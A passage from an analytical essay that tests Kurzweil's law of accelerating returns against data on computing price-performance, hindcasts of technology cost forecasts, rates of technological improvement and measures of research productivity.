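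Sceptical forecasts of hardware can also be wrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 as by far the most likely range for 2045. At Epoch AI's rate, the average chip would pass the top of that range around 2036, so the forecast requires a sharp slowdown that has not yet begun.

### Pricing one graphics card five ways

How badly the formula fails depends on what counts as a calculation. Numbers stored with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to multiply, and neural networks work well at low precision. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for about 1,600 dollars in 2023, shows how much precision affects speed. The card's speeds come from the LessWrong post and from a commenter who corrected the post for listing the 32-bit speed as the 8-bit speed, an eightfold error.

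| What is counted | Trillions per second | Per second per $1,000 | Formula too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 83 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210 |
| 16-bit operations | 330 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 52 |
| 8-bit operations | 661 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 |
| 8-bit, skipping half the multiplications | 1,321 | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13 |
| Single bits (8-bit operations × 8) | 5,288 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 |

The result also depends on the choice of chip. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip priced at about 30,600 dollars, delivers roughly a sixth as many 8-bit operations per dollar as the gaming card. Another commenter suggested pricing such chips at manufacturing cost, because Nvidia reportedly keeps 80 to 90 percent of the sale price as profit. That would raise operations per dollar about tenfold, but buyers can't get chips at that price, and competition could produce that gain only once. Counting only the card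 also makes the recent figures look better, since Kurzweil's earlier machines were complete computers.

Kurzweil's best defence is the hundredfold allowance he made for neural-network calculations from 2000 onwards. Dividing the formula's prediction for 2023 by 100 gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ conventional calculations, only about twice the card's 32-bit figure.

But after the same division, the figure for 2000 no longer fits. It becomes 25 million calculations per second for 1,000 dollars. Kurzweil says in the same essay that the computing power 1,000 dollars could buy was growing by a million instructions per second every day, which would add up to 25 million in less than a month.

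The allowance was also too large. The RTX 4090 performs 8-bit operations eight times as fast as 32-bit ones, or sixteen times as fast if it can skip half the work. And Kurzweil's figure for 2023, 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, seems to count neural-network calculations already. His 2024 book identifies the Google machine as a TPU v5e, a chip designed for neural networks, which performs 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing that speed by Kurzweil's figure gives a price of about 3,000 dollars, at the low end of the estimates in the LessWrong discussion. Applying the allowance to his figure would count the same advantage twice.

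Counting single bits comes closest to making the formula's prediction correct, but a fair comparison would have to count bits for older machines too. A 32-bit processor from 2000 would then score 32 times higher, and a curve refitted to such data would also predict more for 2023.

A fixed factor cannot correct the formula's growth rate. The formula now doubles every 0.9 years and actual chips every 1.7 years, so the gap widens tenfold about every six years. Allowing for a factor of 100 would cover the gap for only about twelve years.

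The kind of calculation measured in Kurzweil's chart keeps changing because the chart follows whichever technology is cheapest. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), the investor Steve Jurvetson's continuation of the chart, moves from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips optimised for neural networks. Switching technologies is reasonable if the aim is to show what customers value. But part of the recent growth comes from giving up generality, since a chip that multiplies matrices very fast may be useless for running a payroll.

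### Moore's law and the exchange with Tuomi

People were already arguing about the choice of measure when Kurzweil's formula was new. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. His colleague David House estimated that computing speed would double every 18 months, and people came to attribute this figure to Moore.

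In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi reviewed the many versions of Moore's law. He complained that people had stretched an observation about the cost of making chips into a law of processor performance, economics and social development. According to Kling's summary of Tuomi's argument, the data show a doubling time longer than the popular 18 months for every version, and perhaps closer to three years. Mollick (2006) also found that the law's reputation did not match its actual performance.

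Tuomi went on to deny that semiconductors had followed an exponential at all. Kurzweil published a rebuttal, and Tuomi answered it. Growth that doubles every three years is still exponential, so a three-year doubling time does not prove Tuomi right. He needed to show that no stable doubling time fits. But as Kling notes, the length of the doubling time matters a great deal for long-range forecasts like Kurzweil's. Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months gives a millionfold increase, while doubling every three years gives only a thousandfold increase.

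Kurzweil had good reason to prefer calculations per dollar to transistor counts. Calculations per dollar also reflect improvements in design, such as letting a processor start one instruction before finishing the last, so price-performance can double faster than the number of transistors. In his essay, he explained that every two years chips held twice as many transistors and their circuits ran twice as fast, which together quadrupled computing power.

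That explanation also suggests why his growth rate did not last. Quadrupling every two years means doubling every year, the pace he reported in 2001. But clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s because faster chips overheated. Without rising clock speeds, his arithmetic gives a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports similar doubling times for price-performance, 2.1 years for graphics chips used in machine learning and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general.

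Tuomi also objected to treating improvements in computers as independent of the economy. Jurvetson, by contrast, calls the growth of computing "exogenous to the economy". Kurzweil's equations fit Tuomi's view, since the growth rate in them depends on spending.

### One break or steady acceleration

Nordhaus built a longer series than Kurzweil's and measured it more carefully. He collected prices and performance for 253 devices and compared how many times each could complete a standard set of tasks in a given time. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds scores 1. The task for early machines was addition. In a 1909 comparison by the calculator maker Burroughs, a clerk with a machine worked six times as fast as one without. Nordhaus used suites of demanding programs for modern computers. He admits that the tasks change over time and that he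 leaves out the cost of software.

By these measures, computing improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, or about 41 to 46 doublings. Absolute levels are even easier to get wrong. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the vertical axis of a graph in a 2001 version of Nordhaus's paper seems to be off by about seven orders of magnitude, though an error of that kind doesn't change the growth rate.

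Nordhaus found one major break in the trend, around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of his paper, puts growth in computer power from 1940 to 2002 at close to 50 percent a year. That is about the same as Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent for 2023 to 2025.

This break helps reconcile Kurzweil's two charts. The 2001 chart includes the slow decades before the war, so a single smooth curve through all the points has to bend upwards. The 2024 chart begins in 1939, when most of the slow period was over, so it looks straight. Two straight lines that meet around 1940 would account for both charts.

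The strongest statistical evidence for acceleration comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They analysed six series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, with and without cost, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They used only the records, the points that beat everything before them, and fitted the curve

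y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

When λ is zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year and reaches zero at a finite date. All six values of λ were negative and statistically significant, so the researchers rejected a single exponential in every case. The dates at which the curves would reach infinity were far too uncertain to be useful.

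Rejecting a single exponential does not establish Kurzweil's double exponential. Nagy and colleagues also fitted the double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break, and compared all the fits using a score that penalises extra parameters. The broken exponential did better than the curve above in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than it in four. The differences were too small for a firm ranking. They expected the broken exponential to predict poorly, since a series that has broken once may break again, and warned that a curve that fits past data well may not fit future data.

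They also wrote that it would be interesting to see which model fit better as more data came in. Their data came from a collection published in 2006. Data on the cost of computing since then favour the broken exponential, which predicts a constant doubling time after the break, over the double exponential, which predicts that the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

### Exponential growth and a rising growth rate

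The table lists the doubling times. The three rows based on hundredfold gains come from a former chip designer's comment on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, which used published prices for the cheapest hardware. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* tracked prices up to early 2017.

| Period | Evidence | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
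| 1939–2023 | Kurzweil's chart of 2024 | 1.55 |
| 1940–2002 | *The Progress of Computing* | 1.7 |
| 1997–2003 | Hundredfold gain in 6 years | 0.9 |
| 2003–2012 | Hundredfold gain in 9 years | 1.4 |
| Up to early 2017 | AI Impacts | 3.7 |
| 2012–2023 | Hundredfold gain in 11 years | 1.7 |
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 |

There is very good evidence that the price-performance of computing has grown exponentially since about 1940. It doubled about every one to three years for most of that time, even as the technology changed from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and specialised AI chips. The AI Impacts figure of 3.7 years is an exception, and if it held for a whole decade on one fixed measure, it would refute the claim that every decade stays within that range. Growth was slower before the Second World War, and by Kurzweil's own formula the doubling time exceeded three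 years until about 1925. Other technologies also improve exponentially. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven studies in which individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term, although some improve much more slowly than computing. Testing how well such trends predict the future requires scoring forecasts on data the forecaster has not seen.

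The growth rate of price-performance rose between the early twentieth century and the 1990s. Kurzweil was right in 2001 that price-performance was doubling about every year, but he took the fastest stretch on record as a stage in a continuing acceleration. Since then the doubling time has lengthened, from about 0.9 years around 2000 to about 1.7. The double exponential requires the doubling time to shorten in every twenty-year period, so it has failed. A new kind of hardware could still bring another burst of growth, but to return to the formula, price-performance would first have to make up a shortfall that was already about 80-fold in 2023.

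## Testing extrapolation on past data

Kurzweil's formula for computing fitted the data up to 2000, but its predictions for later years were badly wrong. Nobody could have foreseen that failure from the fit. Researchers can find out how far to trust a forecasting method without waiting decades. In a hindcast, they apply the method to data that stop at some past date and score the forecasts against what happened next.

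### How a hindcast works

Take a product whose cost has been falling for years. A hindcast goes through six steps:

1. *Fix the measure.* Here it is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit.
2. *Hide the later data.* The cost was 100 in year 0 and 59 in year 5. The forecaster stands in year 5 and knows nothing of what comes next.
3. *Forecast.* The cost has fallen by 10 percent a year. If it keeps doing so, it will be 20.6 in year 15.
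4. *Score.* The cost in year 15 turns out to be 30. The error is ln(30/20.6) = 0.38, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.46. On this logarithmic score, a forecast of half the true cost is as bad as one of twice the true cost.
5. *Repeat from every start date.* The forecaster moves on to year 6, estimates the trend again and makes new forecasts. A record of 34 yearly costs yields 406 forecasts if each one uses the latest six years of data.
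6. *Compare with simpler rivals.* Someone who expected no change after year 5 would have forecast 59, which is wrong by a factor of almost two. Extrapolation did better in this case. A more complicated law is worth having only if it beats both "no change" and a constant growth rate.

Forecasts from one record overlap heavily, so 406 of them provide far less evidence than 406 independent trials would, and a serious test needs many technologies. The person who designs the method for a hindcast also already knows the past. Someone who picks an exponential today knows that exponentials worked well for transistors, so a dated forecast of the future is a harder test.

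### Why a close fit is not a test

A high R² on a logarithmic plot shows that a curve passes close to the data it was fitted to. Suppose a cost falls by 10 percent a year for twenty years and then stays flat for five. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 26 yearly values still has an R² of 0.98, although the cost has stopped falling. If the cost stays flat for another ten years, the line's forecast for the tenth year will be too low by a factor of about 3.5.

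Two series can also match closely just because both have a trend, even if neither influences the other. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted the costs of 51 products to the amounts produced. In about half the cases, a standard diagnostic indicated that the relationship might be spurious for this reason. The researchers therefore used yearly changes instead of levels, and judged their method by its forecasts.

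### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) is the largest comparison of rival laws. It uses cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. In the paper, "Moore's law" means any exponential fall in cost over time. Under Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

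| Law | Cost per unit, y | What cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | B·e^(−mt) | Time, t |
| Wright | B·x^(−w) | Cumulative production, x |
| Wright, lagged | B·x^(−w) | Cumulative production up to the year before |
| Goddard | B·q^(−s) | The current year's production, q |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | B·q^(−s)·x^(−w) | Current and earlier production |
| Nordhaus | B·e^(−mt)·x^(−w) | Time and cumulative production |

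Nordhaus's law fitted the known data well but made such large and erratic errors on the hidden data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the ranking. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which an equation is flexible enough to fit noise in the known data. They compared the other five laws using 37,745 prediction errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, and the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones, probably because of its extra parameter.

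For all five laws, the error grew with the horizon h, in years, roughly as

√|log₁₀(actual cost / forecast cost)| = a + b·h,

where a lies between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. With values from the middle of those ranges, a forecast typically misses by 10 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 3 after twenty. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

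Wright's law's narrow lead over Moore's law is less impressive than it looks, because forecasting with Wright's law requires figures for future production. Researchers use the true figures in a hindcast, but a real forecaster would have to guess them. Lafond and colleagues also used the true figures, and Wright's law still only slightly outperformed Moore's.

The two laws perform so similarly because production itself tends to grow exponentially. If x = A·e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

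y = B·A^(−w)·e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with m = wg. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimated w at 0.380 and g at 0.318. The product is 0.121, exactly the yearly rate at which they found that the logarithm of the price had fallen.

The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Under Moore's law, cost would keep falling as before, while under Wright's law it would keep falling but no longer exponentially. If yearly production of solar panels levelled off after growing at that rate, cumulative production would take about three years to double, then six, then twelve, and each doubling would cut the cost by the same 23 percent. Nagy and colleagues could not tell which law is right about such cases, because their database has too few of them. An exponential fall in cost may therefore last only as long as production keeps growing exponentially.

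### Progress as a random walk

A forecast also needs an error band, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide it should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock nₜ. Each shock shifts the starting point for all later years, so uncertainty grows with each year forecast. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year has no effect on later ones, and cost soon returns to the line.

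If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the horizon in years and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the average squared error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from not knowing the drift exactly. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the bracket is 10 + 20, so uncertainty about the drift contributes twice as much as future shocks. With 33 yearly changes, the bracket is about 10 + 3.

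Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with only six years of data behind each forecast. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula says, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which the simple version ignores. If each shock carries over into the next year with weight θ, the average squared error rises by a factor of about

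(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

With θ = 0.63 this factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors then matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon.

That match is good evidence for how errors grow but weaker evidence for their size, since Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to make the sizes agree. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, it averaged about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors.

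There is also little evidence at long horizons. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one twenty-year forecast. Together they allow 121 such forecasts, 54 of them for American milk, whose record covers 79 years. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change their overall results, but weighting cannot show how well long-range forecasts would work for technologies without long records.

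### A solar forecast with its error band

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to the price of solar panels, which stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and shocks of typical size 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, works out as follows, in dollars of 2013:

- The median price is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about 15 cents.
- The bracket is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8.
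- The average squared error is 0.15² × 1.9 × 25.8 = 1.10, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.05.
- Two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale correspond to a factor of e^2.1, or about 8. The 95 percent band therefore runs from about 2 cents to 1.22 dollars.

The top of the band is higher than the 2013 price. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. So far the price has fallen, as expected. According to figures in pv magazine, a whole utility-scale solar plant, including panels, cost roughly 50 cents per watt in 2023.

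A band eightfold wide on each side can still settle practical questions, such as whether solar panels will probably undercut a competitor whose costs are flat. It is much less useful for dating a distant event. In the same data, the cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with shocks of 0.24. A thirty-year forecast based on those figures has a 95 percent band of about a factor of 130 in either direction. At the average pace, the edges of that band correspond to reaching a given cost almost ten years early or late. Thirty years is also longer than any horizon in the main tests. Kurzweil gives no band of this kind for his computing dates.

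### Models against experts

Energy researchers have since compared such extrapolations with expert judgement. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues checked earlier forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 against their actual costs. Some forecasts came from structured surveys of experts, and others from models that extended past costs using either Moore's or Wright's law. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Union research summary, the technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water.

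The models forecast costs better than the experts did. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

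Other forecasters made the same mistake on a larger scale. Way (2022) notes that most models of the energy economy have overestimated the cost of renewables. pv magazine describes a study of cost projections for solar power, wind power and batteries, about half of which put 2050 costs at or above today's. This record is a problem for people who reject extrapolation as naive, because the cautious forecasts were often less accurate.

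But Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias. In their tests, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years. Extrapolation therefore doesn't err consistently in one direction, so forecasters can't simply correct for it.

Experts do better when they are asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, then used technologies with similar ratings to estimate how quickly its costs would likely fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The method is useful for new technologies, which have no long record to extrapolate.

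An error band from a single model can still be too narrow, because the model itself may be wrong. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers. Forecasters can assume that learning spreads worldwide or stays within a region, and that it applies to a whole plant or to each component separately. These assumptions are all defensible, but they lead to substantially different cost forecasts even at the same learning rate.

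None of the laws that Nagy and colleagues compared has a ceiling, so their comparison did not test S-curves. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, reports one case in which a Lotka–Volterra model, which treats technologies like interacting species, predicted withheld data better than either logistic curves or Moore's law. In another case, a Moore's law model fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 produced forecast ranges that contained all the values for 2014 to 2018, although four years is a short test of a trend that had already lasted more than forty years.

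### The technologies that are missing

Hindcasts can only use technologies that somebody kept records of, and people mostly keep and publish records of things that improve. Lafond and colleagues point out that their database of published experience curves is not a representative sample. Many of its chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the price of the industry's raw materials.

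Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies from their original 66 because they had not improved by a statistically significant amount. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, corn and gas pipelines. Dropping them suited the aim of forecasting technologies that improve. But Farmer and Lafond judged improvement on each complete record, including years that were supposed to be hidden in the hindcasts, so a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. They got similar errors when they repeated the analysis on random halves of their sample, but that check can't show how leaving technologies out of the whole sample affected the errors.

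Suppose that 100 technologies start out improving exponentially, and that each decade one in five of those still improving stalls and disappears from the databases. After thirty years, about 51 are left. A hindcast on those 51 would include no stalls, although each still has a one in five chance of stalling in the next decade.

In *Big and Small*, the radio astronomer Ekers (2009) describes the same effect in science. Radio telescopes had become 100,000 times more sensitive since 1940, and particle accelerators ten billion times more powerful in sixty years, each through a series of technologies that levelled off in turn. Ekers concludes, in what he calls a rather simplified way, that any field that failed to keep growing exponentially has died out, so all active fields are growing exponentially. If he is right, a survey of active fields would find exponential growth everywhere, however many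 fields had failed.

Ekers takes his account of ceilings from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who saw three possible outcomes when a field reaches its ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a reorganisation or new technology starts another period of exponential growth. Kurzweil's law allows only for the third. Ekers mentions the Antikythera mechanism as a reminder that technology can also go backwards. This geared Greek device of about 80 BC predicted eclipses, but its technology then vanished for a millennium.

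Some technologies have stalled. The official air speed record rose from 204 kilometres per hour in 1913 to 3,530 in 1976, doubling about every fifteen years. At that pace it would have reached about 34,000 kilometres per hour by 2026, faster than a satellite in low orbit, but the 1976 record still stands. Costs do not always fall either. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend, and that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled. For decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

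These cases undermine generalizing from the databases to technology as a whole, but not the random-walk method itself, which would have produced a flat forecast for coal with a wide uncertainty band.

### From electric motors to optical fibre

Even among technologies that improve, the rates differ widely. Christopher Magee and Christopher Benson measured 28 technological domains using 71 performance indicators, and *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the results. The table shows a selection of these rates, with the doubling times and thirty-year gains they imply.

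| Domain | Yearly rate | Doubling time in years | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 | 2.5-fold |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12 | 5.5-fold |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 10 | 8-fold |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 7 | 17-fold |
| Aircraft transport | 12.2% | 6 | 39-fold |
| Electronic computation | 33.0% | 2.1 | 20,000-fold |
| Wireless transmission | 50.4% | 1.4 | 3.7 million-fold |
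| Optical transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 | 300 million-fold |

The median rate is about 15 percent a year, less than half the rate for computation. Kurzweil is right that information technologies are mostly at the fast end, but there are exceptions. Sending information by electrical cable improves by only 14.3 percent a year, while LED lighting, which is not an information technology, improves by 36.2 percent. The figure for aircraft can't describe top speed, which has stalled in recent decades, so a technology can stop improving on one measure and still improve on another.

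The domains therefore follow the same type of curve at different rates, and for slow technologies even the type of curve is uncertain. Barry and colleagues found that yields of hybrid corn improved by 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year. In patents from 1985 to 2010, they found a rate of 1.5 percent. Over those 25 years, an exponential at that rate stays within 2 percent of a straight line between the same end points, a difference far smaller than the variation in harvests from year to year.

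Benson and Magee also built a model that predicts a domain's rate of improvement from its patents. Barry and colleagues tested it on a new case, hybrid corn. The model gave the right rate, 1.5 percent, but only when they left out patents filed from 2008 onwards. They explain that patenting practices changed that year. This may well be correct, but the test would have been stronger if the rules for excluding patents had been set beforehand.

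### Whether rates rise

The hindcasts only indirectly test Kurzweil's claim that growth rates themselves increase, because none of the laws tested has a rate that rises on its own. Farmer and Lafond found that their errors shrank as they used longer stretches of past data, up to 16 yearly changes. If rates rose steadily, older data would be misleading and short stretches should eventually forecast best. Rising rates would also make costs fall further than forecast at long horizons, but in these tests costs fell slightly less than forecast.

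Both findings are weak evidence against a general acceleration. If a technology's cost is falling by 10 percent a year, and its rate of decline increases as slowly as in Kurzweil's formula for computing, then after twenty years the cost would be only about 24 percent below a constant-rate forecast. The noise in a single technology's record can easily hide a difference of that size. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of up to about fifty years.

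Progress in individual technologies can speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit follows Wright's law almost perfectly. Yet a statistical test shows that since about 2010 the cost has fallen more with each doubling of the total launched than it did before. The paper's central forecast, which can be checked against future launch costs, has the cost falling from about 3,800 dollars today to 1,600 at the end of the decade and 300 in 2040.

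The longest series on record seems to support rising rates. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, studied more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single measure improved regularly. By their data, the bullet of a Brown Bess musket of 1722 left the barrel with about 3,350 joules of energy, and that of an M27 rifle of 2008 with only about 1,660. They therefore combined muzzle velocity V, effective range D, projectile mass M and rate of fire R into one figure:

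F = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ · V² · D^2.35 · M^0.61 · R^0.39.

On this measure, the M27 scores almost 40,000 times higher than a longbow of 1180, and the growth rate has risen over eight centuries.

But Kott and colleagues chose the exponents to make F grow as regularly as possible. They fitted five growth curves and found a new set of exponents for each, so the measure changes with the curve it is supposed to test. All five fits had an R² between 0.94 and 0.96. They rejected the ordinary exponential partly because its fit gave almost no weight to rate of fire, which armies have always tried to raise.

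They also ran hindcasts, using only data that a forecaster would have had in 1800 or 1900. A curve whose growth rate rises in a straight line had an average error of 11.2 percent, Kurzweil's double exponential 11.4 percent and the ordinary exponential 13.3 percent. A pair of exponentials joined in 1832 had fitted the full record best, but its average error was 15.3 percent, and a forecaster in 1800 could not have foreseen the break. A curve whose growth rate rises with the square of time did worst, at 17.9 percent. Two accelerating curves beat the ordinary exponential, which has a constant growth rate, but only by a small margin and on a measure built to be regular. With only two starting dates and one group of weapons, this is weak support for rising rates in technology as a whole.

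### A checklist for a fair test

What the hindcasts do support is more modest than Kurzweil's law and still useful. For a technology with a record of steady improvement, a constant-rate forecast with an honest error band works reasonably well for up to about twenty years. Anyone who claims more, including a sceptic who predicts a ceiling, can put the claim to a test that meets these conditions:

- *Measure.* Name the quantity, its unit and the source of the data in advance, and keep them for the whole test.
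- *Sample.* Choose technologies by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, and include those that stalled or disappeared.
- *Hidden data.* Keep later data out of every decision, including the choice of curve, the weights in a composite measure and the dates of any breaks.
- *Start dates.* Forecast from every possible date, not only from those that give good results.
- *Rivals.* Compare the method with "no change", a constant growth rate and an S-curve. A claim of rising rates has to beat a constant rate on the hidden data.
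- *Extra information.* Give every method only what a forecaster would have known. A law that needs future production has to forecast that too.
- *Error bands.* State a range for each forecast and count how often it contains the outcome. A 90 percent range should do so about nine times in ten.
- *Weighting.* Stop one long record, or a group of closely related products, from dominating the score.
- *Trend breaks.* Decide beforehand how large and how lasting a change must be to count as a break, whether in the cost of launches or in AI capability.
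- *Failure.* Write down which result would refute the claim, and publish at least one dated forecast that others can score.

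## Counts of innovations and the productivity of research

Cost records show how fast a technology improves, but not how often people invent something new or how much work each improvement takes. Most attempts to measure research productivity have found that a fixed number of researchers achieves less over time. Kurzweil argues that they should achieve more, because each advance makes the next one easier.

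### Huebner's count

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, had long noticed that promised advances arrived later than predicted, according to Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005). For *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Huebner used a list of 8,583 important events in science and technology compiled by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He kept the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number per year by world population. He reasoned that if technology has no limit, innovations per person should rise exponentially because people have ever more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve that peaks when technology is halfway to it.

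He found a peak in the nineteenth century and a decline throughout the twentieth. His fitted curve is

r = 15.11 · P^0.3078 · exp{−0.00001732 · [P^0.3078 · (t − 1832)]²},

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P the population in billions and t the year. From the area under the curve, he estimated that by 2004 technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit, meaning everything worth the cost of developing. It would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. The table gives values calculated from his formula.

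| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 3 | 23 |

Dividing innovation counts by population explains the early peak, but not the lack of acceleration. The division is open to objection because much of the world's population growth took place in poor countries, where few people had the chance to do research, and because Kurzweil's claim concerns total progress, not progress per head. Without the division, the peak moves from 1873 to about 1980, but the total only doubles in that century. A rate of change that doubled every decade would have risen about a thousandfold.

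The source list is a bigger problem. Bunch and Hellemans did not compile it to test Kurzweil's law, which is an advantage, but they had no fixed standard of importance, and no single book has room for a thousandfold increase in events. The futurist John Smart replied to Huebner that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. A new processor may contain hundreds of improvements and still be counted as one event or not at all. Huebner argued that the list instead overcounts, because it lists 37 space shuttle missions separately, but those missions are only about 4 percent of the events his curve gives for the same years.

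The estimated limit depends heavily on the most recent events, whose importance is hardest to judge. Huebner also fitted an exponential to the accumulated total up to 1873, which doubles about once a century. It reaches 90 percent of his supposed limit in 2004, compared with 85 percent for the bell curve. The two curves imply nearly the same number of events per year until about 1970. For 2004, the exponential implies a little over 50 events and the bell curve about 34.

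The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley compared Huebner's figures with other indices in 2012 and found a correlation of 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops at 1950, so the correlation can't confirm a decline after that. *Inventive processes in nature* plots another series of innovations per billion people. Its first seven points come from a timeline of inventions, and its last two come from patent applications, assuming that 2 percent of them are put to real use. Assuming 4 percent instead would double those last two values.

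Counting patents at least avoids having to judge which innovations are important. Huebner found that patents granted to US residents, per head of the US population, peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), the rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. It has since passed that peak. US residents received more than 160,000 patents in 2019, or about 500 per million people, while the scale of Huebner's graph ends at 400. The patent rate has therefore not followed the bell curve. Changes in patent law also affect the rate, so neither the earlier decline nor the recovery shows that Americans' inventiveness has changed.

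### The researchers behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, took a different approach. They chose established measures of progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and asked how much research it took to keep them growing. Their basic equation is

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

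Moore's law is the best-known case that Bloom and colleagues studied. The number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which is a growth rate of about 35 percent a year, and this rate hardly changed between the early 1970s and 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. Research productivity fell by almost 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found declines in every area they examined, including crop yields and the US economy as a whole. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited by the research blog Nintil, reached a similar result outside the United States.

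To see why falling productivity is compatible with steady exponential growth, let A be chip density, S the number of researchers and g the growth rate of A, and write

g = c · S · A^(−β),

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Growth stays steady if S grows at the rate βg. For chips, S grew by about 6.7 percent a year and A by about 35 percent, so β is about 0.19. The exponential continued because the industry kept adding researchers exponentially.

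If S had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown in proportion to

(1 + 0.067t)^5.2,

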